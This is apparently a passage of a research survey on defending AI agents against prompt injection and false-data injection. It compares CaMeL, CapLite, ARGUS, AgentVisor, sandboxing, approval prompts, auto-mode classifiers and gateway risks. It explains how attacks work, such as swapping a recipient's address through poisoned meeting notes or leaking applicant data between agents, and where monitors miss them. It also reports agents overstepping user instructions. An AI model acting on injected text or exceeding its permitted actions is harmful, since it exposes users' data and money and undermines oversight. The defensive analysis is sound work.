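A list of allowed tools cannot stop an attack that needs only the same tools as the user's task. Weng, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *ARGUS*, give the example of a user who asks an agent to pay the latest electricity bill. The list has to include the payment tool, so an attacker who adds a false charge to the bill can get the agent to pay it. The paper also tests ToolFilter, which makes a list from the user's request. ToolFilter reduced the attack success rate from 28.8% to 8.8%, but utility without an attack fell from 92.5% to 65.0%. One likely reason is that a list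 made before the agent has read anything can omit a tool the agent later needs.

A company with several agents can give each one its own list of permitted tools. Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, built a system of six agents for analysing financial documents. The agent that searched documents, for example, could not run code. These limits stopped every attempt to use a tool outside an agent's role. Injections in tool results still succeeded 34% of the time, down from 43%, because an agent can do harm with the tools its role includes.

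### Plans made before the agent reads outside text

An ordinary agent chooses each tool call after reading the result of the last one, so outside text in a result can influence every later call. In a plan-first design, the model writes its sequence of calls from the user's request alone. The surrounding software then carries out that sequence and refuses any other call. A stranger's email cannot add a step, because the plan is complete before the agent opens the email.

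*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposes dividing the work between two models, since some model still has to read outside text such as email. The privileged model receives the user's request and can use tools. Outside text goes only to the quarantined model, which has no tools. The quarantined model's answers go into named slots, and the privileged model can have the software display or send a slot's contents without reading them itself.

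*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) analyses this design with computer-checked proofs. An injection cannot add a tool call, but it can corrupt a call already in the plan. In one example, an agent with access to private notes has to answer an email. The injected text makes the quarantined model quote the notes in the reply, and the agent sends the reply as planned.

### How CaMeL sends Bob a file

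In 2025 researchers at Google DeepMind published CaMeL, which adds checks on data to the two-model design. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains it with an example from their paper. A user asks an assistant to send Bob a document he requested at their last meeting. The document's name and Bob's address are in the meeting notes. The privileged model writes a short program with these steps:

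1. Find the meeting notes.
2. Have the quarantined model extract the document's name.
3. Have the quarantined model extract Bob's address.
4. Fetch the document with that name.
5. Send it to that address.

If an attacker adds text to the notes telling the assistant to delete some files, nothing is deleted, because the program has no deletion step and the quarantined model cannot call tools. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) point out in *CaMeLoT* that the injected text can only change the value of a variable. But the variables in this program include the document's name and Bob's address. If the quarantined model returns the attacker's address at step 3, the last step sends the document to the attacker. The plain two-model design has no defence against this.

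CaMeL labels every value with its source and the people who may read it. A value made from other values inherits their labels, so the address stays marked as coming from the notes. Before each tool call, CaMeL runs a policy, a short piece of code that allows or refuses the call. A policy might let the assistant send a document only to people who already have permission to read it, or make it ask the user about an unfamiliar address, so the attacker's address would fail the check.

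An attacker can still choose any value that the policy accepts. If Bob may read two documents, altered notes could make the assistant send him the wrong one. The user can limit the attacker's choices by specifying more in the request. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) describes a task in which only the recipient's address comes from an outside email. An injection in that email cannot change the subject or body of the message, and the address stays marked as untrusted.

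Labels on copied data do not cover every leak. Suppose a plan sends Bob the word "yes" if the notes mention a merger and "no" if they don't. Bob learns whether the notes mention a merger, even though neither word was copied from them. CaMeL has a strict mode that also labels whatever depends on such a choice. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) note in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* that outside text can similarly influence which of a plan's existing branches runs, though it cannot add a new one.

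A refused tool call can leak information. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* shows that an attacker who sees the full details of the refused call may learn about the private notes, but one who sees only the tool's name learns nothing about them.

The division also helps with privacy. The provider of the privileged model sees the user's request but not the notes, and the quarantined model can be small enough to run on the user's own computer.

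### False data against GPT-5.2 agents

*Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, July 2026) tested these designs against injected instructions and against data injection, which uses false data that an agent mistakes for trustworthy information, such as the name of an email's sender. The agents ran on GPT-5.2 and worked on 96 tasks from AgentDojo. The study used 935 instruction attacks from the existing benchmark and 108 new attacks with false data.

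With no extra layer, the injected instructions succeeded in 0.2% of attacks (about 2 of 935) and the false data in 49.1% (53 of 108). Whichever layer was added, the instructions succeeded at most 0.7% of the time. The table shows how the same layers performed against false data.

| Layer | How it works | Success rate of false data |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 49.1% |
| Llama Prompt Guard 2 | Filters incoming text | 50.0% |
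| AlignmentCheck | A guard model compares actions with the user's request | 45.4% |
| IsolateGPT | Makes a plan first | 40.7% |
| Randomisation | Adds unpredictable marks to the names of data fields | 28.7% |
| CaMeL without policies | Uses a privileged and a quarantined model | 25.0% |
| CaMeL, normal policies | Also tracks copied data | 23.1% |
| Progent | Checks each call against a policy written by a model | 22.2% |
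| CaMeL, strict policies | Also tracks choices that depend on data | 0% |

Without policies, CaMeL stopped about half of the attacks that worked on the unprotected agent. In the rest, false data caused the quarantined model to return a wrong value, which the plan then used.

Because of a bug, normal policies stopped only two more attacks than no policies at all. When the quarantined model extracted a value from a tool result, the software dropped the label showing where the value came from, so the policies treated it as safe. Choi and colleagues reported the bug to CaMeL's developers. The 23.1% figure is therefore weak evidence of how well normal policies would work in a correct implementation.

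No defence in the study stopped every attack and kept the agent useful. Strict policies stopped all 108 attacks but also much of the legitimate work. Without an attack, the agent completed 36.5% of its tasks under strict policies and 86.5% unprotected, or about 35 tasks instead of 83. Progent and randomisation kept utility at 81.4% and 83.3%, but both let through more than a fifth of the false data.

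### Why false data gets through

Model training and the two-model design both try to keep the agent from treating outside text as an instruction. False data can work without being treated as one, because the agent still does what the user asked, but with a wrong name, account or record. A guard model that checks whether an action fits the user's request will therefore usually allow it. AlignmentCheck allowed 94 of the 108 attacks. It referred the other 14 to a person, but gave the right reason in only one of those cases.

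An agent can therefore score almost perfectly on a test of injected instructions and still fail half the time when the attacker supplies false data. False-data attacks are more limited in one respect, because the attacker has to wait for a task that the false data can spoil. If the user asks only for a summary, a false record may ruin the summary, but it won't lead a CaMeL agent to send an email. Tasks that involve payments, replies or code reviews give an attacker many more opportunities. Choi and colleagues also misled real products, including Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI, into running an attacker's commands or accepting malicious code. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google acknowledged their reports.

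The gap between 0.2% and 49.1% probably exaggerates the difference between the two methods. The instruction attacks came from a public benchmark that developers have known since 2024, whereas the data attacks were new. People in the 2026 competition, who could adapt their instructions, beat every model they faced. Choi and colleagues also assumed that the attacker knew the format of the agent's data. Developers may eventually train models to resist this kind of false data, as they did with the older attacks.

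### Accepting only values that the user stated

*CapLite* (Xu, Liu and Nakayama, 2026) is stricter about values from outside. Its software uses fixed rules and the tools' own descriptions to separate tools that only read from those that change something. A model given only the user's request and the tools' documentation then produces a fixed list of changes, such as sending a message or making a payment. The agent can read outside text afterwards to fill in details. Before each change, ordinary code checks that the recipient, amount, account or other sensitive value appears in the user's request.

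The request does not include Bob's address, so CapLite would stop and ask the user to confirm it instead of trusting the notes.

Xu and colleagues compared CapLite with four other layers on 15 open-weight models, 13 of them small, with up to 12 billion parameters. They tested each layer on 13,935 attacked runs in AgentDojo. IPIGuard and DRIFT, like CaMeL, have the model plan its calls in advance, and DRIFT also checks each call against a list of expected values.

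| Layer | Successful attacks | Utility under attack | Tokens per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,322 (16.7%) | 50.2% | 28,000 |
| Progent | 676 (4.9%) | 40.6% | 63,400 |
| IPIGuard | 435 (3.1%) | 35.7% | 60,500 |
| DRIFT | 214 (1.5%) | 34.9% | 28,100 |
| CaMeL | 20 (0.1%) | 27.2% | 93,700 |
| CapLite | 0 | 29.0% | 17,100 |

CapLite takes little compute to run, but its agents failed about seven in ten tasks under attack, while unprotected agents failed half. The small models often left a necessary change out of the plan. The researchers also counted a task as failed whenever CapLite asked for confirmation, but these were only 8–12% of the failures. Removing the check on values raised utility without an attack by 5.6 points on eight of the models, but 106 of 7,432 attacks then succeeded.

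The main attack in these tests was a fixed text. That matters less here than in a test of a filter, because the code compares values with the user's request regardless of the attacker's wording. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) also found no benefit to the attacker from adapting in a test of Progent on an open-weight model, with success rates of 4.2% for fixed attacks and 2.6% for adaptive ones.

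Xu and colleagues also wrote two attacks aimed at CapLite's design. One, which is close to data injection, planted a false record that matched the user's description of the item they wanted. It succeeded in 49 of 104 runs without a layer, 43 with IPIGuard, 32 with Progent, two with CaMeL and none with CapLite. A fixed plan alone gave very little protection, as in the GPT-5.2 study.

CapLite doesn't stop outside text from changing dates, the wording of a message or the agent's final answer to the user. If someone asks when a meeting starts and a false record gives the wrong time, CapLite will not detect the error. The comparison left out one AgentDojo attack that only adds a sentence to the final answer, because CapLite doesn't defend against it.

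### Checking the reasons for an action

ARGUS is meant for tasks in which the agent must act on outside text, such as paying the amount on the latest bill. It records which passages led to each action. A language model labels each passage as sound or doubtful, and further checks test whether the sound passages alone justify the action and whether the action stays within the user's task. The agent can still see doubtful passages, but they cannot justify a payment.

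Weng and colleagues tested the ARGUS defence with 320 attacks on agents running GPT-4o-mini, now an old and weak model. ARGUS reduced the attack success rate from 28.8% to 3.8%. It also reduced the share of tasks completed without an attack from 92.5% to 87.5%, or by two tasks out of 40. Under attack, agents completed 34.1% of tasks with ARGUS and 38.4% without it, so blocking the attacker's action often did not get the user's task done. Of the eight other defences tested, MELON stopped the most attacks, letting through 1.6%, but agents using it completed only 65.0% of tasks when there was no attack.

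The researchers also tested adaptive attacks, rewritten with full knowledge of how ARGUS works, and the success rate rose to 5.9%. Each rewritten attack got only one scored attempt. Most of the increase came from messages passed between agents, where success rose from 2.5% to 15.0%. ARGUS also fails if the false document is the only evidence available. When a forged invoice listed the attacker's account and nothing contradicted it, the payment looked fully justified.

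*AgentVisor* (Ying, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a second model to check the agent's tool calls and keeps outside text away from that model. The second model sees the operator's instructions, the user's request and a short record of earlier tool calls. It checks whether the tool suits the agent's role, whether the call serves the user's goal, and whether the call's details match what the user specified. If a check fails, the agent receives an explanation and can revise the call once. The revised call runs without another check.

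With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the checker, AgentVisor reduced the attack success rate to 0.65% and lowered utility by an average of 1.45% for agents running on GPT-4o and GLM-4.7. Of the eight other defences compared, a small classifier came close on security but cut the GPT-4o agent's utility on AgentDojo from 85% to 40% when there was no attack. Tasks without an attack took about 1.4 times as long with AgentVisor. Under indirect injection, agents completed 66.7% of tasks when they could correct a bad call and try again, compared with 13.3% when the checker simply blocked it.

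AgentVisor's security result is less impressive than it looks. The tests used seven fixed kinds of attack, and in the indirect tests on GPT-4o, six of them succeeded less than 4% of the time with no defence. AgentVisor mainly helped there by reducing the seventh's success rate from 45.1% to 0.7%. The single adaptive attack tested, which used text aimed at the checker, also failed. Ying and colleagues did not test AgentVisor on the false data from the GPT-5.2 study. It would probably have trouble with such attacks, because its checker could not look in the meeting notes to see whether an address really was Bob's.

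### Messages between agents

In a system with several agents, one agent's output becomes another's input. An injection that enters through a web page can reach an agent that never opened the page, in what looks like an ordinary message from another agent.

Paul and Nandy added a cryptographic signature and a record of the contributing agents to every message between their six agents. An agent set aside any message without a valid signature. This cut the success rate of injections through these messages from 31% to 2.8%. It did not change the success rate of injections that users typed (19%) or that arrived in tool results (43%), because neither comes from another agent. Signing added about three milliseconds per message.

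A valid signature doesn't make a message safe, because a hijacked agent can sign a harmful one. The record of contributors therefore presumably accounts for some of the improvement, but the researchers did not test it separately. They used older models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B) and a fixed set of 50 texts for each of 14 kinds of attack. An attacker who adapted to the signatures might succeed more often.

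Peters-Gill and colleagues demonstrated an attack that signatures would not have stopped. They used CaMeL to protect each of three agents running GPT-5.2. One agent read a database of job applicants, a coordinator summarised the results, and a third agent had to send the summary to a colleague. Injected text in the database did not change the first two agents' plans. But the coordinator included the summary in its request to the third agent, which treated the whole request as the user's words. The third agent then also emailed the applicants' data to an outside address. A signature on the request would have been valid because the coordinator had sent it.

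Multi-CaMeL sends instructions and outside data separately, and its software rejects any instruction that contains data from a tool. In tests on five models, AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. Nearly all successful attacks were against two older models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. None worked on GPT-5.5 even without CaMeL, so the test doesn't measure how much the layer would help that model against a better attacker.

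### Lost utility

The main objection to these designs is that they stop agents from doing useful work. A model that plans ahead has to write instructions for handling a tool's result before seeing it, and it cannot change the plan if the result is unexpected. Peters-Gill and colleagues measured this effect on 112 professional tasks that several agents had to complete together, and found that CaMeL reduced utility by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models.

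The researchers reply that better models lose fewer points. For the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the average loss was 13.4 points, and multi-CaMeL added less than one point to that loss. These results are encouraging, but they reflect only the effect of planning ahead, because the researchers ran CaMeL without data-flow policies. The 50-point loss on GPT-5.2 also included the effect of strict policies.

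Tracking data may still hamper an agent even with better planning. Each value inherits the labels of everything that went into it, so after a few steps almost everything in a long task can carry a restriction. *Trident* (2026), which proposes a design for tasks that depend on outside data, calls this "label creep". One possible remedy is to divide the work so that fewer agents handle restricted data. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) modelled many such arrangements and found that they reduce the problem but cannot reliably prevent it. It recommends adding ways to remove a label when it is safe to do so. The defence then also depends on whoever decides when that is safe, because a mistake would let restricted data out.

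### Policies that someone has to write

CaMeL's protection depends on people writing its policies correctly. *SPA* (2026) argues that in any system with separate rules for each tool, one missing or mistaken rule can undo the guarantee. Willison is nervous about leaving policies to users, because he has trouble thinking them through himself even after two decades of security work. If the policy asks the user about every doubtful case, the user may start to approve everything.

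Having a model write the policies saves work but has produced poor policies. In tests by Xu and colleagues, Progent's policies let attacks through on 14 of the 15 models. They also blocked 25–77% of the changes the agents tried to make under attack. In two model families, the larger models were easier to attack under Progent, so using a somewhat larger model does not solve the problem.

CapLite avoids the problem by deriving its policy from the tools' descriptions. Its classification of tools as reading or changing matched independent labels for all 74 tools in the benchmark. The drawback is that its rule treats any sensitive value missing from the user's request as suspect, even one from the company's own address book.

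CaMeLoT looks for policy violations in an agent's plan. It translates the plan into a simplified model of every path the program could take, then checks those paths against rules such as "no computer may be disconnected without approval". If a path breaks a rule, the planning model receives that path as an example and tries to repair the plan before any tool runs. The simplification can make CaMeLoT reject a safe plan. Someone still has to decide on the rules, although a language model can help translate them from ordinary sentences into formal rules.

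### Tasks that no one can plan in advance

If a user leaves the steps to someone else, as in "do what Alice asks in her email", a model that has not read the email cannot write the plan. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) acknowledges that the two-model design does not solve this problem. *Trident* adds that a policy written in advance will be too wide or too narrow, because details such as the payee and the amount may appear only in the email. But writing the policy after reading the email lets the email's author influence it.

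ARGUS lets the email determine the agent's actions, provided the evidence supports each one. This preserves more utility than a fixed plan, but it relies on language models to judge the evidence, so it gives no guarantee. *Trident* instead aims to let outside text have some influence while setting a known, enforceable limit on the worst possible outcome.

Willison describes a narrow case of this, in which a separate agent reads each file and answers only whether it is relevant, and the main agent then sends the relevant files. An injection can get a file wrongly included or left out, but it cannot pass any other instruction to the main agent. This works because the question has a yes-or-no answer, so it does not extend to Alice's email, which may ask for almost anything.

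## Containment around the agent and approval by its user

Containment limits which files, programs, networks and accounts an agent can reach. It doesn't require anyone to plan the agent's steps or recognise an attack, so it can protect even an agent whose task is to do whatever an email asks. Approval lets the user stop an action that containment would allow, but only if the user notices that something is wrong.

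### Where each kind of containment interrupts an attack

A sandbox for files and programs takes effect after injected text has misled the model into producing a harmful command. The command runs, but it can't read the owner's private files or install something that starts with the computer. The sandbox also confines a malicious skill's script if the agent runs it there, but it would not have confined the ClawHavoc malware that users installed by hand.

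Limits on outgoing connections interrupt the next stage, when the attacker tries to get data out or bring in malware. Anthropic considers both network and file isolation necessary. A hijacked agent could send out any key it can read if its network access were not limited, and without file limits it could escape the sandbox and then use the network.

Keeping credentials out of the agent's reach prevents an attacker from stealing a token and using it later from another computer. Cruz's test of OpenClaw showed that hiding a key in one file isn't enough if the agent can read the rest of the machine. According to OpenClaw's documentation page *Sandboxing*, commands in the sandbox don't inherit the host's environment variables, where programs often keep keys. OpenClaw also blocks sharing common credential folders with the sandbox. But if a skill needs a key, the owner has to put it in the sandbox,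 where an injected command may find it. Software outside the sandbox can hold the mailbox token instead and send mail when the agent asks, though a hijacked agent can still ask it to send the attacker's email.

A separate account or machine limits the damage if the agent has no sandbox or an attacker escapes the sandbox. In *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users*, Zheng, Tan and Lin (2026) recommend an account without administrator rights, on a separate computer or a cloud machine if possible. They call the separate machine an "air gap", but that term is too strong for a machine that receives email and holds working tokens.

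OpenClaw can also run coding work on temporary cloud machines. According to OpenClaw's *The trust boundary*, each machine gets credentials that expire after ten minutes and holds no lasting key for GitHub or the model provider. Model requests go through the gateway instead. These measures would not have protected Drift's customers, because the thieves took their tokens from the supplier.

### What restrictions cost coding agents

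*HarnessSecurity-Bench* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested the built-in protections of six coding agents, including Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, all running on the same model, GLM-5.2. The researchers planted misleading instructions and malicious files in the agents' working environment, then ran each task ten times with a protection on and ten times with it off. They counted each harmful effect, such as a secret reaching the attacker's server, so one run could add several to the count. They measured utility as the share of checks on the legitimate work that passed.

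| Protection | Change in harmful effects | Change in utility |
|---|---|---|
| No unapproved network connections | −56.3 points | −24.5 points |
| Read-only mode | −7.5 points | −34.0 points |
| Access limited to certain folders | −48.1 points | +0.3 points |
| List of allowed commands | −48.1 points | −1.5 points |
| List of blocked commands | −40.4 points | +5.2 points |
| A second model reviews permission requests | −66.4 points | −18.3 points |

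Network limits reduced the rate of harmful effects from 57.1% to 0.8%. With the limits, the agents failed 162 more utility checks, 161 of them on work that needed a network connection. They did equally well on local code with or without the limits. Read-only mode was a poor tradeoff in this test, because few attacks worked without it and it stopped the agents from saving changes that users had asked for.

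Blocking a harmful command can also improve the user's work. Some agents had copied a signing key into their reports, which made the reports fail. When the list of blocked commands was on, the key no longer appeared in them.

Readers can't use the table to rank the protections, because the researchers tested each one on a different set of two to four tasks. The attacks also didn't adapt to the protections. An attacker who knew which commands an agent had to avoid could look for another way to do the same thing.

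Many of these protections are off until someone turns them on. Zhu and colleagues examined 40 coding agents and confirmed 205 cases in which an agent had one of ten security settings. One of the ten, automatic approval, removes a protection. The other nine settings accounted for 175 cases, and in 83 of those the setting was off by default.

### OpenClaw's change in spring 2026

Zheng and colleagues write that OpenClaw has run commands in a sandbox automatically since version 2026.3.31 if a sandbox runtime is present. According to the release notes from OpenClaw (2026), when the owner has not chosen where commands should run, OpenClaw now uses a sandbox if one exists and the host computer otherwise. *The trust boundary* still describes sandboxing as off by default, with commands running on the gateway's computer without prompts. An owner who installed OpenClaw and never turned on the sandbox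 therefore gained no containment from the change.

OpenClaw's *Configuration* lists the defaults that apply once the sandbox is on, which are a container with no network connection, a read-only system and a workspace separate from the agent's usual one. Installing packages fails under these settings, so an owner who wants a skill that needs extra software may have to prepare a custom container or loosen the restrictions.

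Owners can also choose to sandbox every session except their main chat. This confines requests from group chats to the sandbox, but if the main chat reads the mailbox, a stranger's email reaches a session that runs on the host. The gateway always runs outside the sandbox, as does any tool the owner has exempted. OpenClaw calls the arrangement "not a perfect security boundary".

Even a perfect boundary would leave the agent able to misuse whatever is inside it, and Zheng and colleagues warn that outside text can still manipulate a sandboxed agent into doing so. For example, an agent with permission to edit a project can damage it or add a security hole to its code. In one of OpenClaw's arrangements, the software copies files from the sandbox back to the owner's computer after each command, including any altered code. An email assistant can forward private messages through the mail tool it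 is allowed to use. Data-flow rules such as CaMeL's can address some of these cases because they restrict how the agent uses what it can reach.

### What a user sees and can judge

An approval prompt appears after the model writes a tool call and before the software runs it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) compares four kinds of approval screen. The conventional one omits details of the call, such as the recipient of an email, and a more informative one includes them. The other two add the relevant policy and the agent's earlier actions, one listing the actions in chronological order and the other arranging them to show their combined consequence. The combined view could help when each step looks harmless. Exporting a customer list may be routine, and so may uploading a file, but a user who sees only the upload may not realise that the file contains the list.

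Users can judge an approval prompt best when they already know the right answer. Someone who asked the assistant to write to a colleague will probably notice a stranger's address, but may not know whether a supplier's new account number is genuine or what a long system command does. An approval prompt would not have revealed the hidden copies in the postmark-mcp theft.

People might avoid these repeated judgments by setting rules in advance. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this with 113 people who had no professional software background. They supervised a simulated agent through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the user's request without any outside attacker being involved.

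One group approved each action, and a second relied on a model to review the actions. The third group set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four consequences: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and reading private information.

The rules gave the weakest protection, blocking 20.1 percentage points less overreach than approval of each action did and 14.5 points less than review by a model. The published counts imply that the rules blocked about 40% of the unwanted actions, model review 54% and individual approval 60%.

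Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions one at a time. They had approved 133 of the 148 unwanted actions that went through in this group. The rules reduced the average number of prompts from 18.0 to 10.9 but did not reliably save time once Yan included setup time.

### Why frequent prompts lose their force

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reported that users approved 97% of permission prompts in its coding agent, up from an earlier figure of 93%. Most commands are safe, so a high approval rate is not necessarily a problem. Anthropic therefore ran an experiment to test whether people would notice a dangerous command.

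A research vendor paid 1,053 testers to do a coding task with the agent. Partway through, the vendor replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

The testers were not working on their own projects and had less to lose than real users, so the 13.6% figure may understate how carefully people protect their own files. The decline during a session is more convincing evidence of fatigue, because the conditions were just as artificial at the start.

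Participants in Yan's study did much better when they approved each action. They answered only 18 prompts about everyday actions, more than a third of which went beyond the request. Anthropic's testers had to notice a single bad command among many ordinary ones. Real attacks are rarer still, so a user may approve thousands of harmless prompts before seeing one.

Some users stop answering approval prompts altogether. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission checks switched off. By June 2026, nearly half of active users of its command-line version had created a rule to approve some system commands automatically.

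Users may pay more attention if the agent asks them fewer questions. Claude Code users rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Some of those rejections surely had nothing to do with safety, but they show that people read some prompts and disagree. A sandbox can also reduce the number of prompts. Anthropic lets users run sandboxed commands without approval, while keeping the limits on files and connections.

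### A model as the approver

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a mode that replaces most approval prompts with automatic checks. Reading files and editing the current project need no check. For riskier actions, such as system commands and web requests, a classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It isn't given web pages, other tool results or the agent's explanations, so injected text can't reach it directly. A separate filter checks tool results and warns the agent about possible injections.

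The classifier first makes a quick decision that errs towards blocking. If it blocks an action, it examines the action again with more reasoning. On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees, this second check reduced false alarms from 8.5% to 0.4%. But on 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond its instructions, it raised the share missed from 6.6% to 17%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action.

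When an action is blocked, the agent receives the reason and usually looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user to approve actions.

In the experiment with paid testers, auto mode blocked 89.0% of the dangerous commands. It blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, while the testers blocked only six that it allowed. Requiring approval from both would have raised the share blocked only to 89.6%. In Yan's results, people blocked slightly more than the model, so the advantage depends on the task and on how tired the person is. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

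Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test indirect prompt injection, with 72 scenarios and ten attempts at each. No attack succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 with auto mode on. But only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models with permission checks off, so the test provides very little evidence about what auto mode adds. It provides more about Auto-review, OpenAI's equivalent for Codex. With GPT-5.6 Sol, attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with Auto-review. The attacks had been optimised against an older Claude model, and OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results.

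In a study from outside the large developers, Zhu and colleagues found that 29.2% of the possible harmful effects occurred when a second model reviewed permission requests, compared with 95.6% when every request went through automatically. The reviewer also blocked legitimate work, and utility fell from 95.4% to 77.1%. The loss varied widely between products. It was only 2.3 percentage points in Gemini CLI, and Claude Code's utility was slightly higher with the reviewer than without it.

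On August 14, 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. By November 12, it was the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Most of these users now have to opt in if they want to approve each action.

### The 47-scenario OpenClaw test

*Don't Let the Claw Grip Your Hand* (Shan, Xin and colleagues, March 2026) reports a test of OpenClaw with 47 attack scenarios and six models. The scenarios included disguised commands, injected instructions, malicious packages and attempts to read files outside the agent's folder. The researchers ran each scenario with OpenClaw alone and then with an added approval layer. The layer allowed commands on a safe list, checked the rest for signs of an attack, and either blocked risky commands or held them for a person to approve.

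The defence rate is the share of scenarios in which the attack failed, either because the model refused or because software blocked it.

| Model | OpenClaw alone | With the approval layer | Extra attacks stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 83.0% | 91.5% | 4 of 8 |
| Qwen3 Max | 68.1% | 72.3% | 2 of 15 |
| GPT 5.3 Codex | 48.9% | 65.9% | 8 of 24 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 27.7% | 31.9% | 2 of 34 |
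| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23.4% | 25.5% | 1 of 36 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 17.0% | 19.1% | 1 of 39 |

The choice of model mattered far more than the layer did. Across the six models, the layer stopped only 18 of the 156 attacks that had succeeded without it. Its rules missed attacks split into harmless-looking steps, and DeepSeek ran all three encoded commands even with the layer on.

No human operators took part. The layer was designed to refuse a command if nobody answered, so every request for approval presumably counted as a refusal in the results. A real person would have approved some of these requests, especially after many prompts. Even a perfectly careful person could not have stopped the other 138 attacks, because the layer apparently never requested approval for them. Shan and colleagues also did not measure how often the layer interrupted legitimate work.

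The average defence rate against sandbox escape was only 17%. Claude had the best result, stopping one of the three scenarios in that category (33%). One other kind of attack had a lower average, 8%, but at least one model stopped half of those attacks. Zheng and colleagues mistakenly give 17% as the average for all 47 scenarios. That average was about 45% without the layer.

The "sandbox" was a folder in which the agent was supposed to stay, so the low figure also doesn't show that attackers can easily break out of containers. In the tests without the layer, the software recorded attempts to leave the folder but did not block them, and the models mostly opened ordinary system files when asked. Shan and colleagues conclude that owners should use containers or virtual machines, which enforce the boundary whether or not the model recognises a problem.

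### Restricted modes and confirmations

Vendors also offer settings that turn off several risky features at once. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) describes one such setting, an optional mode for people such as executives and security staff. OpenAI introduced it for organisations in February and began extending it to personal accounts in June.

Lockdown Mode limits browsing to stored copies of web pages, so ChatGPT sends no live requests to outside sites. It also turns off or limits images in answers, Deep Research, Agent Mode, file downloads and live connections to other services. These restrictions mainly interrupt data theft through routes like those ShadowLeak and EchoLeak used. Injected text can still reach the model through a stored page and spoil its answer.

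OpenAI gives no attack success rate with or without the mode, but a user who turns it on clearly loses much of what makes ChatGPT an agent. An organisation's administrators can keep selected apps and actions available, but each one may give an attacker a way to send data out or change something.

OpenAI's "Elevated Risk" labels are a much weaker protection. One appears beside the setting that gives Codex internet access, with an explanation of the risks. A user who reads it may leave the setting off, but the label does nothing once the setting is on.

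A browser agent that asks before each payment loses less of its usefulness than one in a restricted mode. Most people make so few payments that they can read each request and check the amount and the payee. Confirmation works well against an injected order to pay a stranger, but less well against a forged invoice that appears to come from a familiar supplier. Manifold rated the imitated-click flaw in Claude for Chrome as more severe when the agent could act without asking, but its ratings are judgments and don't measure how many users would have refused if asked.

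## When the layer in between is itself the weak point

Attackers can break into protective layers as they can into any other software. Gateways are an especially attractive target because they carry an agent's traffic and often hold its credentials. In 2026, attackers published tampered releases of a popular gateway, and researchers found resold gateways that changed commands on their way to customers' agents.

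### What a gateway can see and change

OpenClaw's gateway connects chat apps, the agent and the computer that runs the agent's commands. A model gateway, also called a router or relay, passes an agent's requests to model providers such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Companies use one to switch easily between models, combine their bills and keep provider keys out of individual programs.

A model gateway can read an agent's prompts, files and tool calls as plain text, even though the agent's connection is encrypted. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains that this connection ends at the gateway, which opens a second encrypted connection to the provider. The gateway can also change a tool call before passing it to the agent, and the agent's software will accept the new version if it is correctly formed. The provider sees only an ordinary request from a paying account.

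An attacker who controls the gateway can change the model's answer after the model has written it, without having to deceive the model. Training a model to ignore injected instructions gives no protection against this attack.

### The 470 OpenClaw advisories

A security advisory is a notice about a flaw in a program, usually naming the version that fixes it. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) sorts 470 advisories filed against OpenClaw from January 31 to April 15, 2026, by the part of the system that had the flaw.

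| Part of OpenClaw | Advisories | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway | 121 | 25.7% |
| Message channels (connections to chat apps) | 119 | 25.3% |
| Rules for approving commands | 77 | 16.4% |
| Software that carries out tool calls | 69 | 14.7% |
| Sandbox container | 39 | 8.3% |
| Plugins and skills | 28 | 6.0% |
| Context window (the text the model reads) | 11 | 2.3% |
| Other | 6 | 1.3% |

The gateway also had the most serious flaws, with 7 rated critical and 47 rated high. Two of the gateway's flaws could make OpenClaw send the gateway's access token to an outsider's server, and a third let anyone with the token change which commands ran without approval. Together, the three let an outsider run commands on the owner's computer, although none was rated critical.

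OpenClaw works with 15 messaging platforms, and owners can list the people allowed to give the agent orders. Many of the channel flaws arose because several of the platform connections checked a sender's display name or username, which the sender can change, instead of the permanent account number. If an owner had allowed "alice", a stranger who took that name could command the agent. Thirteen of the early advisories describe this mistake. Developers repeated it because each platform's connection had its own code for checking senders. For Telegram, the developers considered matching by username a feature, so an automated test confirmed that it worked.

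### Rules that judge a command by its text

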